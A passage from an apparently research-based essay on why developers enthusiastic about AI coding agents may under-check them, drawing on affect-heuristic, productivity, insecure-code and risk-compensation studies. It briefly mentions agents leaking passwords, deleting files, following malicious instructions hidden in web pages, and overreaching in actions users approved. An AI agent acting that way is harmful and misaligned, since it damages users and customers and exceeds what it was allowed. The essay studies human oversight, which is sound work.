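The net-judgment account can explain most of the same results. Finucane and colleagues expected a person who reasoned analytically to leave the risk rating alone after reading only about benefits. Someone who judges risk and benefit separately would do so, but someone who reports the balance between them would lower the risk rating, because a more useful technology has a better balance. The second experiment therefore does not show whether feeling or net judgment changed the ratings. The result for low benefits fits neither account well, since fewer benefits should worsen both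 the feeling and the balance.

People may also draw reasonable inferences from what they read. The text on the benefits of nuclear power mentioned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity. A reader might infer that such a widely used technology must be fairly safe, and so rate its risk lower. Efendic and colleagues also raise the simpler possibility that some people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

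Asking each person about only risk or only benefit makes net judgments less likely. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, did this with 575 young adults in Sweden. One group rated the risks of 64 activities, another rated the benefits and a third rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.86 when separate groups gave them and −0.85 when the same people gave both. The inverse relationship therefore does not depend on the same people answering both questions.

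However, a person who sees only the question about risk could still consider the benefits. The activities also included taking cocaine and drinking water. Cocaine is more dangerous than water and does people less good, so rating it higher in risk and lower in benefit may simply be accurate.

In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Students who solved more of them tended to treat risk and benefit less like opposites (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.32 after adjusting for general intelligence). This fits the idea that the affect heuristic is a shortcut careful thinkers can override. Developers may be better than most people at resisting a tempting first answer, and if so the heuristic could be weaker among them. But a sample of 41 is too small to establish the link even among students.

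A better approach is to measure feelings directly, as psychologists did in two cybersecurity studies with 63 and 233 participants. They also measured perceived risk and benefit, and found evidence that the affect heuristic influences how people see online risks. Coding agents carry similar risks, since they can also leak passwords or run malicious code. But when feeling and perceived risk go together, either may influence the other, because people can come to dislike something after judging it dangerous.

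The effect can be weak outside the laboratory. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* (2017), Watson, Zizzo and Fleming found that people who saw more benefit in illegal file-sharing tended to see less legal risk in it. The correlation was −0.153 for music and −0.202 for e-books. The researchers call this fairly strong compared with the average of −0.12 for the group without time pressure in Finucane's study, but perceived benefit explained only 2% of the variance in perceived risk for music and 4% for e-books. If the relation is about as weak for coding agents, a developer's excitement about them would be a poor predictor of how much danger that developer sees.

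People can also take a risk for its benefits without underestimating it. In an article on the affect heuristic, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives the example of someone who reuses a weak password. They may know the password is risky but care more at that moment about getting into the website. A developer in a hurry may turn off permission prompts for the same reason. More warnings would not help much in that case, and the article recommends making the secure option more convenient.

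### Enjoyment and excitement may work differently

The affect heuristic treats enjoyment of a tool and excitement about its possibilities alike, as good feelings. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that specific emotions affect how people judge risk in different ways. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but in their studies angry people were optimistic about future risks and fearful people were pessimistic. They proposed that this is because anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, while fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control.

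Under this theory, the appraisal-tendency framework, happiness and hope should also differ. Both are pleasant, but happiness comes with a sense of certainty and control, and hope does not. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans and added hope to the emotions measured. Participants filled in questionnaires about how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful they generally were, then compared their own chances of 23 events, such as a heart attack, a stolen car or a good job offer, with those of other online workers of the same age and gender.

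Happiness and hope were linked to different kinds of optimism. When Lu and colleagues analysed all four emotions together, happier people expected fewer bad events (coefficient 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) but not clearly more good ones (0.04, −0.09 to 0.18). More hopeful people expected more good events (0.40, 0.32 to 0.48) but not clearly fewer bad ones (−0.03, −0.10 to 0.04).

If feelings about coding agents worked the same way, a developer who enjoys using an agent might underestimate its dangers, while one who is excited about its possibilities might see the dangers clearly but expect greater benefits. Both could give the agent the same permissions, but only the first would learn something new from a warning about deleted files.

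Applying the findings of Lu and colleagues to enthusiasm for a technology is speculative, because they measured people's general dispositions, not their feelings about a technology. Happy people also tended to be hopeful (a correlation of 0.69), so the difference between the two emotions depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, more hopeful people did expect fewer bad events. Lu and colleagues also did not repeat Lerner and Keltner's one experiment that induced emotions, so their results can't show that emotion changes judgment.

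The replication only partly supported the Appraisal-Tendency Framework. The framework predicted that hope would affect people's judgments as fear does when an event's certainty and controllability were unclear, but hopeful people were optimistic about those events. In the peer reviews published in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), Max Primbs recommended tests that can show whether an effect is too small to matter, because a statistically nonsignificant result does not establish that there is no effect.

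Seeing less risk is also different from choosing a riskier option. Participants in the replication chose between a safer and a riskier programme for dealing with a pandemic. Neither happiness nor hope clearly predicted their choice when the analysis included all four emotions. Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which Bartholomeyczik and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found no evidence that positive emotions from an unrelated source affect risky decisions. Feelings about the agent itself could still matter, but these findings are a reason not to assume that happy developers take more risks.

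### What people feel about AI

Surveys about AI show the familiar inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the AI topics that people saw as riskier tended to be those they saw as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.524. How positively people viewed a topic correlated even more strongly with the benefit (0.904) and risk (−0.800) they saw in it.

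Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for nearly all the differences between topics in how positively people viewed them. This fits the affect heuristic, in which both ratings come from the same feeling, but it would also happen if people first considered the risks and benefits and then formed an opinion. The researchers' analysis assumed the second order, treating risk and benefit as influences on the overall view.

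Expertise does not seem to remove the pattern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that AI experts, like the public, tended to see less risk where they saw more benefit. But perceived risk influenced the experts' overall opinion of AI less than it did the public's, while perceived benefit influenced both groups about equally. The researchers suggest that familiarity may make risks seem less important. Developers who use agents every day may be closer to the experts. They may also have good reasons for giving risk less weight, such as knowing how to undo a mistake.

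Some people see AI as both very useful and very risky. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites a growing number of such findings and concludes that attitudes towards AI are often ambivalent. A simple version of the affect heuristic does not explain these people's views, because if a single good feeling about AI shaped both judgments, they would see less risk.

Many developers seem ambivalent in this way. The engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) considered AI coding assistants indispensable and said that work that once took days or weeks now took hours. Yet they had persistent doubts about the security of the code. More experienced engineers could name specific weaknesses, while junior engineers more often relied on review to catch security problems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most respondents found coding more enjoyable with agents,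 and most were also very concerned about leaked secrets.

Even if developers have mixed feelings about a tool, liking it could still slightly reduce the risk they see in it. Nearly all developers may worry about leaked passwords, but the most enthusiastic may worry a little less. A developer can also depend on a tool without liking it.

Developers can enjoy working with agents and still keep control of them. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), survey participants rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. Some said that agents had made programming fun again or reduced their stress. But these experienced developers preferred working with the agent to delegating to it completely, and they led the conversation when using it to explore ideas. With enjoyment this high, though, such a group contains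 few unenthusiastic developers to compare with the rest.

Enjoyment and loose control go together in vibe coding, in which people build software by talking to an AI and often put experimentation and fun ahead of precision. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) analyses accounts of the practice, including one that describes it as "close to magic". The researchers propose that trust helps people become absorbed in the work and enjoy it, but warn that it can also increase risk. The accounts cannot show that enjoyment made anyone less careful, because people who prefer fun to control may be the ones who take up vibe coding.

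Developers' feelings about AI are also mixed. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers criticised themselves while using AI assistants and blamed themselves for relying on them too much. A developer may be delighted that a feature works but feel guilty about not having written it. It is hard to say which feeling would influence how they judge risk, and guilt could make them check more carefully.

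The same developers were more willing to use AI when they knew a task very well or did not know it at all. On a familiar task, they can easily spot the agent's mistakes. On an unfamiliar one, they may badly want help but have little idea what could go wrong, which leaves more room for feeling to influence their judgment.

Confidence in AI may affect how closely people pay attention rather than how much risk they see. Wu and colleagues cite research in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it.

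### A developer delighted by an agent

Suppose two developers use the same agent on identical laptops, each with a key to a production database. One is delighted with the agent, and the other finds it merely useful. The affect heuristic predicts that the delighted developer will estimate a lower chance that the agent leaks the key or deletes the wrong files. The gap between their estimates should grow when they have to answer quickly.

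Good news about the agent's abilities is also likely to make its unrelated dangers seem smaller. If a new version writes better code, a pleased developer may feel safer letting it read web pages, even if it is just as likely as before to follow malicious instructions hidden in them. Developers can also overestimate how much time AI saves them, so their excitement may begin with an exaggerated benefit.

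A lower estimate of risk can be justified. A developer who likes an agent because it has worked for months without an accident is responding partly to evidence of safety. Liking the agent is misleading when it comes from something unrelated to the danger, such as an attractive interface. It can mislead even more when the developer likes a quality that adds to the danger, such as resourcefulness.

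To test the prediction, researchers would need to change how developers feel about an agent without changing its abilities or dangers. They could recruit 700 developers who already use agents and give each a disposable copy of a realistic laptop, with fake passwords and a fake production database. Half would use the agent through a lively, attractive interface and half through a drab one, with the same speed, code and mistakes in both. A random half of the developers using each interface would read a dry note about how much time the agent saves, making four groups of 175. Everyone would rate how much they liked the agent and how useful it was. They would then estimate in how many of 1,000 sessions on this laptop the agent would leak a password or delete a file outside the project, with half of each group answering under a time limit. Finally, they would choose a permission mode and work through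 a series of permission prompts, a few containing harmful commands. Developers who turned prompts off would see the same series afterwards, so researchers could compare everyone's attention.

The question should ask for a number of sessions because that is harder to answer with an overall judgment of the agent than "How risky is this agent?" With 175 people in each group, a comparison between any two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

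If the attractive interface made developers like the agent more and expect fewer accidents, without making it seem more useful, that would be good evidence that liking the agent lowers the risk they see in it. If only the note about saved time lowered their estimates, and liking did not change, developers would more likely be inferring that the agent is safe because it is useful. If developers with the attractive interface gave the same estimates as everyone else but chose looser permissions, that would suggest that they accept more risk without seeing less of it. They might also choose the same permissions but approve more of the harmful commands because they were paying less attention.

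Even then, the result would be ambiguous, because developers might take a polished interface as a sign that the company had also been careful about security. The researchers would need to ask developers what they thought of the company's engineering as well as how much they liked its agent.

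## Felt and measured productivity, and when skipping checks is a sound bet

A developer who lets an agent act unchecked may have judged the danger correctly. If the agent saves hours of work every week, an occasional deleted folder could be an acceptable loss, and the developer's feelings would not be needed to explain the choice. Some of what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues is consistent with weighing risks against benefits. How closely they oversaw an agent depended on the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, as well as on trust and time pressure.

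Skipping checks is a sound bet only if the time saved is worth the risk and developers estimate both reasonably well.

### How much agents help

The best evidence of large gains comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who were using Claude Code or the command-line version of Copilot in the second week of January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into a team's shared code. To estimate what these engineers would have produced without the tools, they used the output of colleagues who never adopted either one.

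Over almost four months, the adopters at Microsoft merged 24% more pull requests than expected (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Their gain was still 20% in March and April, whereas an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

The engineers chose to adopt the tools, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the comparison did not account for. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no gain, as they should have. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure, since splitting one change into three raises the count. The researchers, who work for a company that sells these tools, did not measure code quality, which they call the most pressing open question.

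More code does not always help a company deliver better software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on building software with AI, reports that by the time of a large industry survey in 2024, developers widely expected individual gains, but organisations' delivery speed and stability were already getting worse. The review also traces the most repeated productivity figure, 55% faster work with Copilot, to a single two-hour exercise with 95 developers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a time saving of about 21% in a trial with 96 engineers at Google, with a wide margin of error.

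Some estimates for 2026 are far higher. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and these estimates were roughly 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR's researcher treats the figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People may spend ten minutes with an agent on a task that they would never have spent three hours doing without one.

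According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the estimated value of an average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic based the value on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and could not see whether anyone used the results.

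Sessions met Anthropic's strictest test of success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. An enthusiastic beginner may therefore benefit less from taking the same risk.

### Feeling faster than the clock shows

In early 2025, developers could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time, though they were free not to use AI at all.

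Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the tasks, the developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it). But the developers misjudged AI's contribution, even after many hours of using the tools.

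The developers may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed because they confused effort with time. Some said the work felt easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may also have knowingly accepted slower work because it was more pleasant. The trial does not show that the developers who liked AI most misjudged its effect most.

The slowdown finding is now dated. It came from developers using early-2025 tools on large, complicated projects they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or later systems.

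METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI seriously affected this experiment. More of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks unaided. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from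 $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time saved, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. That estimate rises to about 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and people that the analyst chose to favour high speed-ups.

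The developers who refused to work without AI are probably among the most enthusiastic. Their refusal shows they expect large gains, but it also keeps researchers from testing that expectation in a trial.

Surveys can reach these people, but they record only what people believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ when, for example, people use AI to quickly build a polished dashboard that matters little to the project.

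A developer who judges AI by speed could therefore overstate its benefit considerably. Tripled speed suggests a gain of 200%, while the answers about value suggest 40% to 100%. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more realistic.

METR also asked respondents what permissions they gave their agents, but its report does not analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether people who report the largest gains also check the least.

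METR knows of only one study that compared felt and measured productivity gains in the same people, its own trial of 16 developers. Nobody has repeated that comparison with the agents of late 2026, which may save enough time that even optimistic developers' estimates are correct.

### Believing that insecure code is safe

Developers can misjudge risk as well as speed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 worked without one.

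People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On one task, which was to add a name and an age to a database, 36% of the assistant group left their code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. Only one of the 14 people without the assistant made that mistake. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Within the assistant group, those who had written insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who had written secure code did.

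The control group was small, and when the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Newer experiments have not reproduced that difference. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Code security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one.

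False confidence has been more persistent. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete one security task with Copilot and a different one without it. Copilot helped them produce working code but did not significantly improve its security. Many developers did not realise their finished code was insecure, although they knew the researchers would evaluate security. Only two had mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. However, attributing the overconfidence to Copilot would require evidence that developers judge their unaided code more accurately.

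The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* doubted the security of AI-written code but seldom raised the issue while working. In the coding sessions, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems on their own.

These experiments tested how people judge code, which a team can still review before customers use it, but a developer who approves a command may have no later chance to catch a mistake. The affect heuristic is also not the only possible cause of the false confidence, because code that runs correctly can look safe even to someone who doesn't particularly like the assistant.

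### Calculating the break-even chance

Skipping checks is a sound bet when the time saved is worth more than the added chance of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss.

In an invented example, a developer gets 100 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, or almost 17 minutes in total. At $90 an hour, the prompts cost $25 a day. The only accident worth worrying about would cost $10,000. Dividing $25 by $10,000 gives a break-even chance of 1 in 400 per day, so skipping the prompts is a good bet only if it adds less risk than that.

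Suppose an enthusiastic developer thinks the prompts cost $50 a day and sees only half the true danger. This developer will accept a perceived chance of up to 1 in 200, which is really 1 in 100. Each error doubles the accepted risk, so together they raise it to four times the break-even chance. Over 250 working days at that level of risk, skipping prompts would save $6,250 and cost $25,000 on average.

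No study has measured how much developers overestimate the benefit of skipping permission prompts or underestimate the danger. A developer could plausibly think the benefit is twice what it is, given the gap between reported speed and reported value, but that gap concerns AI as a whole. The assumption that a developer would think the danger is half what it is remains a guess, because the experiments on the affect heuristic measured changes in ratings, which do not translate into probabilities.

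The large gains at Microsoft do not show whether skipping checks is worthwhile either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not compare permission settings, so it is unknown how much of the 24% increase in merged pull requests came from letting agents run unchecked. If that increase were worth 24% of an eight-hour day, the agent would bring in about $173 a day at the same hourly rate. In the example, only $25 a day depends on skipping the prompts, so a developer who attributed the full $173 to bypass mode would overstate its benefit about sevenfold.

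The added chance of a loss also depends on how well the developer checks. Suppose an unchecked agent would cause the $10,000 accident once in 300 days. If the developer would catch every such accident at the prompt, skipping prompts adds a 1 in 300 daily chance of the accident and is a bad bet. If the developer would catch only half, skipping adds a 1 in 600 chance and is worthwhile, because the prompts take the same time but prevent less harm.

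People may check agents' actions poorly. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which agents overreached.

Small changes to the set-up can move the break-even chance a long way.

| Change to the example | Saved per day by skipping prompts | Cost of an accident | Break-even added chance per day |
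|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $25 | $10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| The agent works in a disposable container | $25 | $90 | About 1 in 4 |
| The agent asks only about its five riskiest actions | $1.25 | $10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Ten of the prompts also cost five minutes of concentration each | $100 | $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The accident costs $1 million | $25 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

In the container, an accident loses an hour's work, so turning off every prompt makes sense even if something goes wrong once a week. On a laptop with access to production, it may make sense to skip 95 routine prompts but keep the five that matter, since answering those takes less than a minute a day. A developer who compares only "all prompts" with "no prompts" would miss this option.

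Many developers seem to want agents that would make the bet safer. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Limits on what an agent can reach and a reliable way to undo its actions both reduce the possible loss.

### Broken concentration and rare disasters

A prompt from an agent often delays work by more than ten seconds. A developer who is concentrating on another problem has to stop, work out what the agent wants and then find their place again. An agent that stops for approval at midnight may do nothing until morning. But Wu and colleagues point out that an agent that continues on a wrong assumption can create work that someone has to fix later.

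If ten of the day's 100 prompts each take away five minutes of concentration, skipping prompts saves $100 a day. This developer can reasonably accept a 1 in 100 chance of the $10,000 accident. The enthusiast accepted the same risk by mistake, and the two developers' settings would look identical.

Enjoyment can also be a benefit. A developer who likes working without interruptions gains from bypass mode even if it saves no time, and might knowingly accept some extra risk for that enjoyment.

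The break-even rule is less reliable for very large losses. Under the rule, a 1 in 40,000 chance of losing $1 million is no worse than a certain cost of $25. A large company might accept that, but the accident could ruin a freelancer, who might sensibly pay much more than $25 a day to avoid it.

Personal experience also gives little warning of rare losses. At the break-even chance for the $1 million accident, a developer would have one every 160 years on average. If the true chance were four times as high, the average would still be 40 years, so the developer could misjudge the danger for an entire career without finding out. By contrast, someone with a 1 in 100 daily chance of a $10,000 accident would have two or three a year and probably notice.

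A company can learn faster by pooling its developers' experience. With 1,000 developers at the break-even chance, it would expect about six $1 million accidents a year.

### When someone else pays

At work, the savings and the losses often fall to different people, though the example so far has assigned both to one person. If an agent deletes a production database, the employer pays to restore it and customers lose access to the service, while the developer may face only a stressful week and an uncomfortable meeting.

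Suppose the developer values skipping the prompts at $25 a day but would personally bear only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss. The developer's break-even chance of a loss is then 1 in 40 a day, ten times as high as when all the losses count. A developer could accept that risk while understanding the danger perfectly and having no enthusiasm for the agent. An enthusiast in the same position who valued the benefit twice as highly and estimated the chance of a loss at half its true level would accept a true chance of 1 in 10 a day.

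METR notes that employers, not workers, capture the value of what employees produce with AI. If a salaried developer spends the 17 minutes saved on more work, they may gain little except relief from a tedious chore. Even so, workers seem to value the tools for themselves. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and answers varied enormously.

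The mismatch can also make developers too careful. A developer who expects to lose their job over a deleted database may keep manually approving harmless commands that the employer would let run without review.

Customers are in the worst position. If an agent leaks their addresses or medical records, they bear part of the loss, but they get little or none of the time saved and usually don't know that anyone took the risk. Skipping checks could benefit both a developer and an employer even if the total harm to customers exceeded what the developer and employer gained together.

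## Whether safeguards lead developers to take more risk

Moving a coding agent from a laptop into a disposable container makes its accidents much less damaging, so a developer can reasonably stop reading permission prompts. Safety researchers call this response risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The container still reduces the expected damage, but by less than if the developer kept checking as carefully as before.

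The stronger and disputed theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they prefer, so a safeguard has no lasting effect on harm unless it also changes that level. Evidence that people respond to safeguards by taking more risk supports risk compensation, but it supports homeostasis only if the added risk cancels nearly all of the safeguard's benefit.

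Both ideas grew out of research on driving. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper that doubted whether better brakes would make driving safer, because drivers would soon get used to the shorter stopping distance and leave themselves less room to stop. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman turned this into a model in which drivers trade safety against speed and other pleasures of hard driving. A safety device makes speed less dangerous, so drivers go faster and lose some of the added safety. The model does not predict how much they lose.

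Peltzman's data suggested that drivers offset the entire safety gain by taking more risk. He found that American vehicle safety rules of the 1960s had not lowered the road death rate, and that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. In 1984, Crandall and Graham analysed a longer period and also found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars.

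### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed risk homeostasis theory in the 1980s. In his model, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on the benefits and drawbacks they expect from risky behaviour and from cautious behaviour. For a driver who is late for work, arriving on time is a benefit of speeding and a fine is a drawback. A lower insurance premium is a benefit of driving slowly, and boredom is a drawback.

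The driver compares this target with the risk they perceive. If the road feels safer than the target, they speed up or pay less attention until the two match. If it feels more dangerous, they slow down, take the train or stay at home. The accidents that follow eventually change how dangerous people think driving is, and drivers make the comparison again. Wilde expected the balance to hold across a whole population over months or years, so a single driver's behaviour on one day is weak evidence for or against the theory.

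Enthusiasm for coding agents would raise a developer's target level of risk, because an enthusiastic developer expects more benefit from letting the agent run and finds each prompt more tedious. If the affect heuristic applies, enthusiasm also lowers perceived risk. Either change leaves perceived risk below the target, so the developer checks less.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped immediately, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. In Wilde's account, the roads felt more dangerous than they were, so people drove very carefully until they learned otherwise. The figures also fit the simpler explanation that drivers paid closer attention until the unfamiliar situation became routine.

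The target level of risk makes the theory hard to test. Vrolix reports the criticism that Wilde never explained in detail how people set this target or how researchers could measure it. If behaviour is the only sign of a person's target, a lasting fall in accidents can always be attributed to a lower target.

### Taxis, seat belts and a driving simulator

Anti-lock brakes let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop. In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company had them in part of its fleet, and the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared those taxis with similar ones that had ordinary brakes. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, recorded sharper turns and generally riskier driving in the taxis with anti-lock brakes.

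The company then made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. The next year, the fleet's accident rate fell sharply. Until then, drivers had gained from faster trips while the company paid for most of the damage, much as an employer pays when a developer's agent deletes a database. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the new rules caused, because there was no second fleet under the old rules to compare with.

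Drivers seem to compensate less for equipment they cannot feel working. In a 1997 study, Sagberg and colleagues found that taxi drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. Vrolix explains that a driver can feel better brakes at every stop, while an airbag does nothing noticeable until a crash.

Seat belt laws had a large net benefit in some studies. William Evans and John Graham analysed deaths across the 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, so they rejected homeostasis. But in states where police could fine people for not wearing a belt only if they had already stopped them for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. If drivers were compensating by taking more risk, people outside the car suffered much of the harm.

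Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor (1996), in *Risk homeostasis theory*, tried to observe compensation directly with 70 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove once behind cars travelling at 20 to 30 miles an hour and once behind cars travelling at 30 to 40. Oncoming traffic moved at the same speed both times, so overtaking the faster cars left less room for error.

In the condition meant to be more dangerous, participants had fewer collisions with other vehicles and attempted fewer risky overtakes. Hoyes and colleagues interpret this as overcompensation and call it the clearest support so far for Wilde's theory. But participants also drove faster and closer to the car in front, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They may have attempted fewer risky overtakes because they had less need to pass a faster car. The researchers reject that explanation, partly because two people in a pilot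 test said the faster condition felt more hazardous.

They also concede that, under the theory, people may at first respond too little, too much or exactly enough to a change, so almost any short-term result would have fitted it. The experiment also tested how people respond to a new danger. Developers who receive a new safeguard face the opposite change, and people may react more strongly to a threat than to protection.

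In 1986 Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, compared risk homeostasis theory with accident data and rejected it because he thought the evidence was clearly against it (Renaud and Warkentin, *Risk homeostasis in information security*, 2017). Wilde published a reply the same year. He was still defending his position in 2002, when the *British Medical Journal* printed his debate with two critics, Robertson and Pless, under the title *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*.

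Wilde argued there that safety policy should aim to lower the risk people are willing to take, and again cited countries that had changed sides of the road. The critics doubted that people could hold a risk constant when they so rarely experience an accident. They pointed out that drivers in Newfoundland did not drive more riskily after a seat belt law, and that people with airbags still fasten their belts. Their main evidence was that car occupant deaths per mile in the United States fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and that changes to vehicles accounted for 90% of the fall.

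A falling death rate per mile does not by itself refute Wilde, since people who feel safer may also drive further. But they would have had to drive almost three times as far to cancel a fall of nearly two-thirds. Partial compensation has much better support than homeostasis, and the amount of compensation varies greatly between safeguards.

James Hedlund, whose work Vrolix summarises, proposed that people compensate for a safeguard only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and they are free to do so. Claude Code's auto mode meets all four conditions for many developers. They notice that the prompts have gone, they can start longer tasks, they gain from the extra work, and nobody stops them unless an employer controls the settings.

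### Tests in computer security

Risk compensation in computer security is hard to test experimentally, for both practical and ethical reasons. Participants must believe they could lose something, but researchers cannot ethically let them lose their files or savings. In a simulation, participants may simply play to win. Renaud and Warkentin add that people judge computer risks poorly, that a short experiment can miss changes that take months, and that participants may try to look responsible because security advice labels behaviour "good" or "bad". They conclude that no experiment could isolate risk homeostasis and still be both realistic and ethical.

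They also describe Zhang and colleagues' survey of 176 people about security policies. Those who felt well protected by technology were less inclined to follow the policies. A sense of control accounted for this link, so the reason may be that respondents felt able to handle problems themselves, rather than risk compensation. The survey also measured intentions, which people do not always act on.

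*The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after adjusting for the possibilities that the software alerted users to incidents other people missed and that users bought it after an attack. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use.

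Among people without paid antivirus software, those who considered certain e-mail habits riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents. People with the software showed no such pattern, perhaps because they relied on it instead of their own caution. This difference between the groups disappeared after five years of use. Jardine describes the results as a test of the plausibility of a revised version of homeostasis, in which protection can do harm at first and makes little difference later. The incidents are self-reported, and people who pay for antivirus software may differ from others in ways the adjustments missed.

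A smaller study by Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, found little risk compensation. The researchers monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year and collected 249 survey responses. People with antivirus software were not significantly more likely to turn off system updates or delay installing them. They were more likely to have had a virus before, which may be why they installed the software.

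One participant wanted protection because "I like to poke around on the Internet". This person already liked taking risks and sought a safeguard for that reason. Some developers may likewise set up a sandbox because they already want to let an agent run freely. In a survey taken afterwards, the sandbox would appear to have made them more willing to take risks.

Antivirus software is also a weak comparison for auto mode. As Renaud and Warkentin point out, it mostly works out of sight, so it may not meet Hedlund's first condition.

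### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

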